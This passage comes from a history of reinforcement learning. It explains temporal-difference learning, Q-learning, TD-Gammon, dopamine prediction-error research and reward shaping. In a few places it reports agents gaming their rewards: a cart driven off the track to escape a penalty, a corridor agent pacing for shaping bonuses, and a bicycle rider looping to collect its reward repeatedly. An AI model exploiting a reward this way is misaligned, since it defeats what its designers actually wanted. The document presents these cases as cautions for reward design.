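With λ = 0, an error affects only the state the agent has just left, which is the simple rule used in the table. With λ = 1 and no discount, the agent in effect learns from the final result. Sutton proved that this second setting gives the same total changes as Widrow and Hoff's rule if predictions are weighted sums of features and the agent applies the changes at the end of each sequence. The agent also doesn't need to store the whole sequence.

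In the corridor with λ = 0.8, the traces of the three cells at the exit are 0.52, 0.72 and 1, so the single error of 1 raises their values to 0.26, 0.36 and 0.5 in the first episode. The fading charge on the capacitors in Minsky's 1951 machine served a similar purpose, although that machine made no predictions. The actor in the pole-balancing system also uses traces, so after a fall its tendency to make the most recent pushes changes most.

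### The random-walk experiment

Sutton compared different values of λ on a task simple enough for him to calculate the correct predictions. A walk starts in the middle of a row of seven states, labelled A to G, and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches either end. The learner predicts the chance of the walk ending on the right from each of the five inner states. The correct answers for B to F are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6.

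Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten random walks each and tried seven values of λ from 0 to 1. In one experiment, the learner went through each set repeatedly until its predictions stopped changing. The average error was lowest with λ = 0 and highest with λ = 1.

This is surprising because with λ = 1 the method is Widrow and Hoff's, which is known to give the smallest possible error on the training data. But the predictions that best fit ten past walks may not be the best for future ones. Sutton proved that repeated training with λ = 0 gives the same predictions as estimating the probability of each step from the data and then calculating the values exactly from those estimates. In the board game, that means rating the new position by the full record of the bad position instead of by a single lucky game.

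In the other experiment, the learner saw each set of walks only once. The results were again worst with λ = 1, whatever the step size, but the best value of λ was about 0.3. With λ = 0, information moves back through the states too slowly for a single pass. Sutton pointed out that a learner could avoid this by working through each walk backwards, but it would then have to store the walk and wait until it ended.

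In the random walk, the next state depends only on the current one, so the experiment favours methods that rely on this property. Sutton acknowledged that his board-game example did not prove temporal-difference methods better on balance. The random walk does show that the conventional method can perform worse than they do, even on a very easy problem.

He also proved that in tasks of this kind the predictions with λ = 0 converge on average to the correct ones, if the step size is small enough and the learner can adjust the prediction for each state separately. This was the first proof that a temporal-difference method converges to the right answer. The theorem applies only to predictions for a fixed policy, so it does not cover an actor that changes its policy while the critic learns.

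### Watkins and the link to Bellman

Watkins spent three years at Cambridge trying to formalise Jean Piaget's theories of how intelligence develops in children. He made no progress and left without a doctorate to work for Philips Research Laboratories in Surrey. He recalls in *Reinforcement Learning: some history* that Philips sent him to a machine learning workshop in Irvine, California, in 1987. Bored during one talk, he interrupted to ask whether the speaker had done any work on animal learning. The speaker replied that it had all been done. Sutton liked the question, introduced himself in the coffee break and gave Watkins some of his papers, including the one on pole balancing.

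Watkins read that paper repeatedly on the flight home. The algorithm worked, but it seemed unrelated to any theory he knew, so he looked for a relevant one in the company's small and rather out-of-date library. There he found *Applied Dynamic Programming*, Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus's 1962 book, which introduced him to Markov decision processes and to ways of calculating the best policy when every probability and reward is known in advance. Watkins asked what an animal could learn if it lived inside such a process, experiencing one state at a time, without knowing the probabilities or rewards.

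His answer was that the agent could do dynamic programming a step at a time, using its own experience. Barto, Sutton and Watkins set out the argument in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* in December 1989. If the agent's current values do not satisfy Bellman's equation for the policy it is following, it could use the difference between the two sides to correct them. But the agent doesn't know the probabilities, so it cannot calculate the expected values in the equation. It can instead use the reward it has just received and the value of the state it has just reached. The difference calculated this way is the temporal-difference error.

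The can-collecting robot shows why this substitution works. Under its best policy, a high charge is worth about 13.8 and a low charge about 12.4. Searching with a high charge always brings two cans, and half the time it leaves the charge high. When the charge stays high, the agent's target is 2 + 0.9 × 13.8, or about 14.4. When the charge ends up low, the target is about 13.2. The average of the two targets is the correct value, 13.8. If the agent adjusts its estimate in small steps, the errors in the two directions cancel out over many searches.

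The actor improves the policy according to the critic's values, much as Howard's policy iteration does, but it does so before those values are exact. Barto, Sutton and Watkins also connected the theory with psychology, with rewards corresponding to primary reinforcers, such as food, and learned values to secondary ones.

Barto happened to spend the spring of 1989 on sabbatical at King's College, Cambridge, where Watkins had been a student. He commented on a draft of Watkins's thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), and became its external examiner. Watkins submitted the thesis that May. The Association for Computing Machinery gave Barto and Sutton its 2024 Turing Award for developing the foundations of reinforcement learning (ACM, 2025).

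Others had come close to the same theory a decade earlier. In 1977 Ian Witten described a controller for Markov environments that used a temporal-difference rule, and sketched a proof that its predictions converged. Sutton credited him with the method, but noted that the proof left out many steps and that the theorem appeared to be false. In the same year, Paul Werbos proposed "heuristic dynamic programming", which used learning rules to approximate dynamic programming. Barto, Sutton and Watkins knew of nobody who had connected the two before him. Werbos published the idea in an article on forecasting global crises in a yearbook of systems theory, which may be one reason it had little influence on AI researchers. He later developed his own approach to reinforcement learning in parallel with that of Barto, Sutton and Watkins.

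### Q-learning

To choose an action using the values of states, an agent must also know which state each action leads to. If the second cell is worth 0.9 and the first 0.81, for example, the agent must know which action leads to the second cell. The pole-balancing system avoided this requirement by giving the actor its own set of weights. Watkins found a simpler method, in which the agent learns a value for each action in each state. He wrote this value as Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards.

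After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the agent applies the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)].

Here maxᵦ Q(s′, b) is the highest value the agent currently gives to any action b in the new state. It replaces V(s′) in the temporal-difference rule. For the corridor, with +1 for leaving and γ = 0.9, the correct values are as follows.

| | Step right | Stand still |
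|---|---|---|
| First cell | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Second cell | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Third cell | 1 | 0.9 |

Once the agent has learned this table, it only has to choose the action with the higher number in each row. It does not need to know where the actions lead or how likely they are to succeed.

The agent can also learn the best policy while following another. Suppose it steps from the first cell to the second, then stands still for ten turns to see what happens. The delay doesn't lower the value of stepping right from the first cell, because the rule uses the best action available in the second cell, not the one the agent took next. Singh and colleagues describe this as separating exploration from control. A critic that evaluated the agent's actual behaviour would give the first cell a lower value because of the delay.

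### Conditions for convergence

Watkins's thesis sketched a proof that the Q values converge to the correct ones. Peter Dayan, a graduate student at Edinburgh, wrote to tell him that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1, which means a zero chance of failing to converge. Watkins and Dayan published a full proof in *Q-Learning* (1992). It applies to Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, and requires the following conditions.

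| Condition | Reason |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps a separate number for every action in every state. | An update to one value then cannot disturb another. |
| The rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. | The returns are then finite. |
| The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. | It could otherwise miss a good action after a few unlucky results. |
| For each action in each state, the step sizes add up to infinity. | The agent can then recover from any starting value, however wrong. |
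| The squares of those step sizes have a finite sum. | The steps then shrink fast enough for the effects of chance to average out. |

Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both the last two conditions. A constant step of 0.5 does not, because its squares add up to infinity. That constant step works in the corridor, where nothing happens by chance, but the can-collecting robot's values would keep moving up and down after each search. Steps of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on shrink too fast, because they add up to only about 1.64.

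The proof uses an imaginary card game. Watkins and Dayan wrote each step of the agent's experience on a card, with the state, action, reward, next state and step size α, and stacked the cards in order. The bottom card holds the starting values. To take an action in the game, a player goes down the deck to the first card with the same state and action and tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card and moves to its next state, with only the cards below left to play. On tails, the player looks further down for another matching card. A player who reaches the bottom receives the starting value, and the game ends.

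The rules of the card game use the same weights as the learning rule, which gives a new result weight α and all earlier results together weight 1 − α. The agent's Q values are therefore always exactly right for the game. As the deck grows, the game's probabilities and rewards approach those of the real task, so the Q values must approach the correct values for that task too.

The cards don't have to come from one continuous run, so an agent can learn from scattered pieces of experience. It can also reuse old cards. Watkins and Dayan observed that if it did so indefinitely, it would find the best actions for the sample of events it had seen, which may differ from the best actions in the environment.

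The theorem does not cover methods that estimate values with a formula or a neural network, and Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with such methods. Bradtke found an example in a standard class of control problems. One algorithm based on Q-learning was guaranteed to reach the best controller for many of these problems, but a slightly different one was guaranteed to find the correct values only if it started close enough to them. The proof also does not cover updates that use rewards from several steps, as eligibility traces do.

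These limits are serious because large tasks have too many states and actions to store a separate number for each pair, the same curse of dimensionality that rules out exact dynamic programming. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee in many of the cases where learning would be most useful.

It is also hard to try everything infinitely often, although Watkins and Dayan argued that no method could guarantee the best policy with less when outcomes involve chance. The theorem does not address how to explore efficiently. Watkins now thinks of reinforcement learning as half an algorithm, with the control of exploration as the other half. In a 500-by-500 grid he uses for teaching, the agent picks up roundabout habits in areas it has already visited often. High starting values would make it try everything, which works in a grid of that size but not in a much larger task.

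### Rewards from the designer and values from the agent

Samuel and Newell had both expected the designer to define what counts as progress during a game. With temporal-difference learning, the designer can reward only the final result, and the agent learns which earlier situations are good or bad.

Unlike a reward, a learned value can be corrected by experience. Suppose somebody locks the door at the end of the corridor after the agent has learned its values. When the agent steps right from the third cell, it now stays where it is and gets no reward. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, each attempt lowers the third cell's value by 5%, and the other cells' values fall as the agent passes through them again. If the designer had instead rewarded the agent for reaching the third cell, it would go on collecting that reward after the door was locked. This is a practical reason for Sutton and Barto's advice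 to keep hints about how to reach a goal out of the reward.

The theory also connected learning from reward to control engineering, where many problems consist of tracking, or keeping a system close to a given target. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) contrasted tracking with optimisation and presented reinforcement learning as a simple, direct form of adaptive optimal control. It is direct because the agent improves its actions without first building a model of the system.

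An agent can still benefit from a model. In 1990, Sutton described Dyna, a family of designs for agents capable of latent learning. A Dyna agent learns how its environment works and uses approximate dynamic programming to plan with what it has learned.

The designer still has to decide what the agent can observe, which actions it has, how steeply it discounts future rewards and what earns a reward. Temporal-difference errors can correct the agent's predictions of reward, but not a mistake in the reward itself. If the pole-balancing task penalized the controller only when the pole fell, and reaching the end of the track ended the trial without a penalty, the controller could avoid the penalty by driving the cart off the end before the pole fell. The critic would learn to assign that plan a value of zero, the highest possible return.

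## Tests in backgammon and in the brain, 1992–2026

At the start of the 1990s, most evidence that learning from delayed reward could work in practice came from small simulations. Two results then persuaded many people outside the field. A program taught itself to play backgammon nearly as well as the best human players, and recordings from monkeys' brains showed a signal that closely resembled the temporal-difference error.

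### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a board in opposite directions, blocking each other and sending exposed checkers back. The first to take all their checkers off the board wins. If the loser has not taken any off, the win is called a "gammon" and counts double. There are 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so a program cannot search far ahead and has to judge positions.

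Tesauro's *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) compares two ways of training a neural network to play backgammon. His earlier program, Neurogammon, learned from recorded expert games and won the backgammon championship at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself.

TD-Gammon's network takes in a description of the board and outputs four estimates, each side's chances of an ordinary win and of a gammon. Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.2 for White, and 0.25 and 0.05 for Black. White's expected score is then 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 − 0.25 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.55 points. The program evaluates the position after every legal move and chooses the move with the best expected score for the side to move.

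The only reward comes at the end of the game and depends on which of the four outcomes occurred. Until then, the temporal-difference error is simply the change in the network's prediction from one position to the next. For each output Y, the program changes the network's weights by

change in weights = α(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ)(∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + …).

Here ∇Y lists how much the prediction would change if each weight rose slightly, so the rule makes the largest adjustments to the weights that most influenced the prediction. The powers of λ pass part of the correction back to earlier positions, as Sutton's eligibility traces do. After the last move, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁.

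The network started with random weights, so both sides moved at random at first, and games could last for thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed checkers and protect its own. The best network that received only the number of checkers at each point had 40 hidden units. After 200,000 games it played about as well as Neurogammon, which had learned from experts and also had hand-designed inputs, such as the strength of a blockade.

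Tesauro then gave the self-taught network those same inputs, and it became much stronger than any earlier program. Versions of this network played some of the world's best players.

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net score in points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, late 1991 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0, 1992 | Several leading players | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
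| 2.1, by 1995 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Versions 2.0 and 2.1 also looked ahead through the opponent's possible replies. The matches were small samples for a game with dice. If each game moves the score by about two points, luck alone would typically shift the total over 40 games by about 13. The experts' analysis of individual moves is therefore better evidence. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, studied dozens of the program's games and concluded that its judgement of complex positions was far better than his own, although he was still better on some technical points.

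The program also changed how people played. For about thirty years, experts had almost always played certain opening rolls by moving a checker to an exposed but useful point. TD-Gammon rated moving one of its back checkers more highly. To compare the two moves, it played out the game from each resulting position thousands of times with different dice rolls. The program was evaluating its own choice, so the test was not independent, but players who tried the move did well in tournaments. By 1995 nearly all experts had adopted it.

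### What made backgammon suitable

No theorem guaranteed that combining a neural network with temporal-difference learning would work. The network's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than the difference between a good move and a slightly worse one. But Tesauro found that the errors for similar positions were similar. If two moves are really worth 0.30 and 0.27, and the network estimates 0.42 and 0.39, it still picks the better one.

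The dice also helped the program learn, by taking it into positions it would not otherwise have chosen. In a game without chance, a program that plays itself may explore only a narrow set of positions and settle on a bad strategy. The dice helped bring even games played with random moves to an end, so the network always received a reward eventually. They also made the chance of winning change gradually from one position to the next, which is easier for a network to learn than a sharp division between won and lost positions.

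Self-play and the dice may have mattered more to TD-Gammon's success than temporal-difference learning did. The comparison with Neurogammon does not settle this, because the two programs differed in both their learning rule and the games they learned from. A fairer test would keep the self-play and change only the learning rule.

The result gives the theory limited support. It shows that a reward at the end of a long game can be enough to learn a difficult skill. But the rules of backgammon already express the goal as a number of points, so the result does not show that other goals can be turned into rewards. Even in backgammon, the right reward depends on the situation, because a player who needs one more point to win a match gains nothing extra from a gammon.

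### A million games instead of a thousand years

Learning from reward had a reputation for being slow, but TD-Gammon led Barto to compare such learning with dynamic programming instead of supervised learning. TD-Gammon needed more than a million games, while a single sweep of dynamic programming would have taken over a thousand years. At 55 positions a game, a million games visit at most 55 million of backgammon's roughly 10²⁰ positions, or about one in two trillion.

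Learning from simulated games saves computation because most positions almost never occur in real play, so the program spends little time on them. If the aim is only to estimate a strategy's average score, the number of simulated games needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of positions in the game. The drawback is that TD-Gammon found only an approximation to the best strategy, and playing against itself shaped that approximation.

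Barto's student Robert Crites applied the approach to simulated elevators to keep passengers' waits short. He estimated that the system had over 10²² states. After 60,000 simulated hours of operation, which took four days on a workstation, the learned controllers did better than the best conventional methods that he and Barto knew of. Crites and Barto never tried one in a real building, because Crites took an unrelated job as soon as he had his doctorate.

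Both programs now belong to history. Later game programs went much further, including AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which mastered games without dice.

### Juice, a light and three kinds of response

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. By the 1990s, experiments with rats had suggested that it might signal reward itself. Rats would press a bar to stimulate pathways associated with dopamine neurons, often choosing this over food, and rats given drugs that block dopamine's effects were slower to learn to press a bar for food.

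Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, argued that dopamine signals errors in the prediction of reward. Wolfram Schultz had recorded the activity of single dopamine neurons in monkeys, Peter Dayan had worked with Watkins on the proof for Q-learning, and Read Montague was a theoretical neuroscientist. Montague recalls in an article from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that an earlier study of the idea was rejected seven times before it appeared in 1996.

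In one of Schultz's tasks, a light came on, the monkey touched a lever, and a drop of juice followed. At first, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, they fired less than usual at the moment the juice should have come.

To compare this with the temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), suppose that the juice is worth 1 and that γ is 1.

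| Event | Temporal-difference error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Juice before training | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Burst |
| Light after training | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | Burst |
| Juice after training | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | No change |
| No juice after training | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Pause |

The light still causes an error after training because the monkey can't tell when it will come on, and until it does, the monkey has no particular reason to expect juice within the next second or two. A neuron that signalled reward itself would have kept responding to the juice, and one that signalled the expected return would have stayed active between the light and the juice.

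The theory also fits a result from psychology called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then plays a sound with the light before the food, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

The match had limits from the start. Only 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons showed these responses. To explain why the pause came at the right moment, Schultz and colleagues had to assume that the brain represents each instant after the light separately, with its own adjustable prediction. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain might do this.

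### Switching dopamine neurons on and off

A signal can resemble the temporal-difference error without causing any learning. Researchers could directly test whether dopamine signals cause learning by using optogenetics, in which neurons are genetically modified so that light switches them on or off. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, single out a 2013 experiment on blocking in rats by Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues. The rats had already learned that one cue predicted a reward, so they should have learned little about a second cue added to it. But when the researchers stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons as the expected reward arrived, they learned about the second cue too. Other experimenters found that switching dopamine neurons off had the effects of a negative error.

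The review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes a similar effect in monkeys. The monkeys saw one picture before juice alone and another before juice plus stimulation of their dopamine neurons. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, they came to prefer the second picture.

These experiments show that dopamine can drive learning, but not exactly what is learned. In the temporal-difference theory, a positive error raises the value of whatever came before it. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which rats received stimulation while learning which events followed which. The rats associated cues with the particular events that came next, whether or not those events were rewarding, but the cues did not become valuable to them. Dopamine may therefore help an animal learn how its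 environment works, which is closer to Tolman's latent learning than to Thorndike's law of effect.

In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues tested a version of the theory borrowed from AI research, in which the learner makes many predictions of the same reward instead of one. If a cue leads to 0 or 10 drops of juice with equal probability, a prediction that is adjusted equally for positive and negative errors settles at 5. One that is adjusted three times as strongly for positive errors settles at 7.5, and one with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. Together, the predictions show how much the reward varies as well as its average.

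Dabney and colleagues found signs of such biases in mice. Dopamine neurons differed in how large a reward had to be before they fired more than usual, and those that needed larger rewards tended to respond relatively more strongly to positive errors. The researchers could partly reconstruct the range of possible rewards from the neurons' activity. This is evidence that the error signal is richer than the single number in the 1997 theory.

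Other findings are harder to reconcile with the standard theory. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes a 2019 study of mice in a virtual maze, in which some dopamine neurons responded to movement or to things the mice saw. Nathaniel Daw, one of the researchers, had expected the theory to explain the data easily. He and his colleagues later proposed that each neuron computes an error from only part of the information available to the brain, so the full error appears only across the whole population.

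### Learning backwards from the reward

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposed replacing the prediction-error theory with a model named ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"). In this model, an animal that receives a reward searches its memory for events that precede such rewards more often than expected by chance, and dopamine signals that the current event is important enough for the animal to look for its cause.

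Looking forward from a cue to a reward can give a very different answer from looking back from the reward to the cue. If every reward follows a tone, but only one tone in ten leads to a reward, the tone is a poor predictor of reward, even though an animal looking back from a reward will always find a tone.

Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests in mice for which the two theories made different predictions. In one, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, every 12 seconds on average. The dopamine response rose over the course of the test in every mouse, whereas the prediction-error theory implies that it should be largest at the beginning and then decline slightly, as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not seem to be gradually learning that they liked it.

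In another test, the researchers permanently lengthened the delay between a tone and the sugar from 3 seconds to 9. The mice adjusted their licking, but their dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly. Whether this contradicts the temporal-difference theory depends on the discount factor, γ. If γ is 0.9 per second, the longer delay reduces the tone's value from 0.73 to 0.39. If γ is 0.99, the value falls only from 0.97 to 0.91, a drop that would be difficult to detect.

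Joe Paton, who repeated some of the tests, told The Transmitter that prediction-error models could explain most of the data. He thought the tests refuted one version of the theory, not the whole class. Vijay Namboodiri, the senior researcher behind ANCCR, accepted the point but said that no single version explained all the results. This matters because a theory that needs different assumptions for each experiment could end up fitting any result.

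Simulations of ANCCR also failed to reproduce the results of one dopamine experiment, according to *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay in The Transmitter defending the older theory. In the experiment, mice moved through a virtual corridor towards a reward. When the researchers suddenly moved a mouse closer to the reward, its dopamine activity briefly rose, and when they moved it further away, the activity briefly fell, as a signal based on the change in value should. The essay also cites TD-Gammon as evidence that temporal-difference learning uses memory efficiently, which shows that the method is practical but not that brains use it.

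### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Qian, Burrell and colleagues published a more direct test in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025). They taught mice that an odour led to water 75% of the time, then gave some of the mice extra water without warning. These mice licked less in response to the odour, and their dopamine response to it fell. Other mice received the same amount of extra water, but always after a different odour. Their licking in response to the first odour hardly changed, and their dopamine response to it fell less.

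In both groups, the first odour preceded half of the rewards, so a model based only on what preceded each reward should predict the same result for both. A temporal-difference model can predict different results if it also learns the value of waiting between trials. Water delivered without a cue raises that value. If the odour is worth 0.75 and the value of waiting rises from 0 to 0.3, the prediction error when the odour appears falls from 0.75 to 0.45, ignoring discounting.

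The explanation depends on how the model represents the waiting period. One version, which assumed that mice could time the whole task perfectly, wrongly predicted a similar fall in both groups, because the extra water came equally often in each. Qian and colleagues also trained neural networks on the task with temporal-difference learning, and the networks developed representations similar to the best one the researchers had designed by hand. This partly answers the objection that the researchers had chosen a representation because it was convenient.

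Namboodiri's group answered with two studies early in 2026. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave mice sugar water after a short tone. The mice needed 94 trials on average to learn the connection when trials were a minute apart, but only about 9 when they were ten minutes apart. Both sets of mice therefore learned after about an hour and a half of training, although one had received ten times as many rewards. With the longer gap, the dopamine response to the tone also appeared in about a tenth as many trials.

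Temporal-difference models do not specify how the learning rate should depend on the time between rewards, so a defender could add a rule for it. Burke and colleagues added one, but the model still fitted the data less well than ANCCR. They also found that the pause after a missing reward appeared long after the response to the tone. In the simplest version of temporal-difference theory, both come from the same learned value, so they should develop together.

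In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) trained mice to expect sugar after either of two tones and then stopped rewarding the first tone. Mice that heard only the unrewarded tone during this stage stopped licking in response to it, but relearned it within a few trials when the sugar returned. Mice that still received sugar after the second tone relearned the first as slowly as they had originally learned it. ANCCR predicts this because each reward that comes without the first tone weakens the memory connecting them. Suppressing dopamine neurons when the sugar arrived prevented the memory loss. None of the prediction-error models the researchers tested explained every result.

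Meanwhile, Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard, which had also run the odour experiment, looked for the circuit that computes the error. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) examines the connection from the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, to dopamine neurons. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports that stimulating one type of striatal neuron produced a burst in dopamine neurons, followed by a delayed inhibition. The dopamine neurons therefore in effect subtract what has just happened from what is happening now, which approximates the term γV(s′) − V(s). The circuit did this even in untrained mice.

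These results strongly support the idea that dopamine neurons respond to changes in value, because they provide a mechanism as well as a resemblance. They are weaker evidence that animals learn to act this way, because the researchers measured changes in the mice's facial expressions, not their choices. Namboodiri told Mesa that the results do not rule out ANCCR, which also involves a difference between the current and previous states.

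As of mid-2026, neither theory explained all the data. Dudhabhate and Costa count the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but note that the simple model works best in simple tasks. Researchers mainly disagree about whether an improved temporal-difference model can explain the exceptions or they require a different kind of learning.

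### Prediction errors and an animal's goals

Even a perfect match between dopamine and the temporal-difference error would not prove that an animal's goals are rewards, because the formula takes the reward r as given. In the experiments, r is the juice or sugar that the researchers chose to give a thirsty animal. Daw told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines the value of a reward.

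Schultz and colleagues defined reward as the positive value an animal ascribes to an object, an act or a state of its body, and noted that this value changes with the animal's condition. The definition is useful in experiments, but if "reward" covers whatever an animal values, the claim that animals pursue rewards is nearly circular. Thorndike faced the same difficulty in defining a satisfying state.

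Jesse Goldberg and colleagues found that when a young songbird practises a song, its dopamine neurons signal errors in the singing. When adult males were offered water while a potential mate was answering their song, the neurons stopped responding to the water and responded to the female's call. The recordings fit a male that maximises a single reward that depends on the situation, but they also fit one with several goals that take priority at different times. To support the first description, researchers would have to show that the bird trades off water against company consistently, as the axioms of utility theory require.

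The error signal can also occur without the behaviour it is supposed to produce. When Burke and colleagues rewarded only half the tones, two of the ten mice never learned to lick in anticipation, although their dopamine neurons had come to respond to the tone.

The success of ANCCR would also not refute the idea that animals maximise reward. Like the other theory, ANCCR starts from events, such as receiving sugar, that matter to the animal before any learning. The two theories differ on how an animal learns what leads to those events, and neither explains why those events matter.

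## How rewards are designed, inferred and generated by the agent, 1990–2026

From about 1990, researchers studied where rewards come from. Some asked how a designer should write a reward, or how to infer one by watching somebody act. Others built agents that generated their own rewards.

### Shaping and the pacing agent

When the only reward comes at the end of a long task, designers often add smaller rewards for progress. They call this shaping, a term from animal training.

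Suppose the agent in the three-cell corridor can now step left as well as right. Leaving still earns +1, and the designer adds +0.5 for every step towards the exit, including the step through the door, with no penalty for stepping back. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight out has a return of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1.5, or about 2.17. An agent that paces between the first two cells forever collects 0.5 on every other step, for a return of 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.63. The designer added the bonus to hurry the agent out, but the agent now gets a higher return by staying.

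In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated rider to balance and then reach a goal. When they rewarded it for riding towards the goal, it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward again on every lap.

A year later, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a rule that removes such loops. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, sets it out. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

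F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the potentials of the three cells are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the potential outside is 0.

| Move | Calculation | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| First cell to second | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 | 0.45 |
| Second cell to first | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second cell to third | 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Third cell to outside | 0.9 × 0 − 1 | −1 |

A round trip between the first two cells now earns 0.45 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0. Walking straight out earns 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.81 × (1 − 1) = 0.81, the same as without shaping.

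The same cancellation happens on any path. Each state's potential is added to the return when the agent arrives and subtracted, with the same discount, when it leaves. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent's actions can't change it. A policy that is optimal with the extra reward is therefore also optimal without it. The potential outside has to be 0 because the agent never leaves there, so any other value would not be cancelled.

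A good potential can make a task much easier. A designer who already knew the correct values of the cells, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, would not need an agent to learn them, but they show the effect. With these values as the potentials, every step towards the exit earns a total of 0 and every other move earns less than 0, so the agent learns of a mistake immediately.

Wiewiora proved that adding Φ(s) to all of a Q-learning agent's starting Q values can replace the extra reward. With either method, the agent makes the same updates from the same experience. The resulting Q values differ by the same amount for every action in a state, so an agent that chooses by comparing actions behaves identically either way. This supports Sutton and Barto's advice to put hints into the starting values. It also means that a badly chosen potential can slow learning, just as badly chosen starting values can.

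Ng, Harada and Russell's rule has influenced practice less than its guarantee might suggest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that potential-based rewards hardly sped up learning when a humanoid robot was trained to run, although they were less sensitive to the scale the designer chose. Most successful robot controllers have used ordinary shaping, which has no such guarantee.

### Working backwards from behaviour

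Some goals are easier to demonstrate than to write down. A good driver can balance speed against safety without being able to say exactly how much of one to give up for the other. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell posed the problem of finding a reward that makes the observed behaviour optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes their view that the reward is the most succinct and transferable description of a task. If somebody adds a fourth cell to the three-cell corridor, a policy copied from the original has no entry for it, but the reward for leaving still applies.

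For the observed policy to be optimal, no other action may lead to better states on average. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) write this condition, for every action a, as

(Pₐ − P*)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≤ 0.

Here R lists the reward for each state, P* holds the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and Pₐ holds the probabilities if the agent always takes action a. The expression (I − γP*)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the observed policy. These conditions are linear, so a computer can easily search for an R that satisfies them. But R = 0 always satisfies them, since every policy is optimal when every reward is zero. Ng and Russell therefore chose the reward that gave the observed policy the widest margin over the alternatives. They presented this as a heuristic that does not guarantee the chosen reward is the agent's own.

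Suppose an observer watches an agent in the original corridor, where it can only step right or stand still, and it always steps right. The agent may be receiving +1 for leaving, or it may equally be receiving nothing for leaving and a penalty for standing still of 0.081 in the first cell, 0.09 in the second and 0.1 in the third. Adding the ideal potential to the first reward produces the second. In each cell, the advantage of stepping right over standing still is the same under both rewards.

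The difference matters if somebody adds a passage from the corridor's third cell back to its first. An agent rewarded for leaving will still leave, but one penalised only for standing still has no reason to prefer the exit to walking in circles.

### What choices can reveal

People do not always choose the best action, and their inconsistency is informative. Many methods assume that someone in state s chooses action a with probability

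exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ),

where the sum runs over all actions b, and a larger σ (sigma) means more random choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how two fields reached this formula separately. Economists assumed that people respond to influences the observer cannot see, while machine-learning researchers added a bonus for randomness to the reward. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two models predict the same behaviour.

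If σ is 1 and someone steps right 73% of the time and stands still 27%, stepping right must be worth about 1 more than standing still, because the logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1. But these choices do not show whether the two actions are worth 1 and 0 or 101 and 100.

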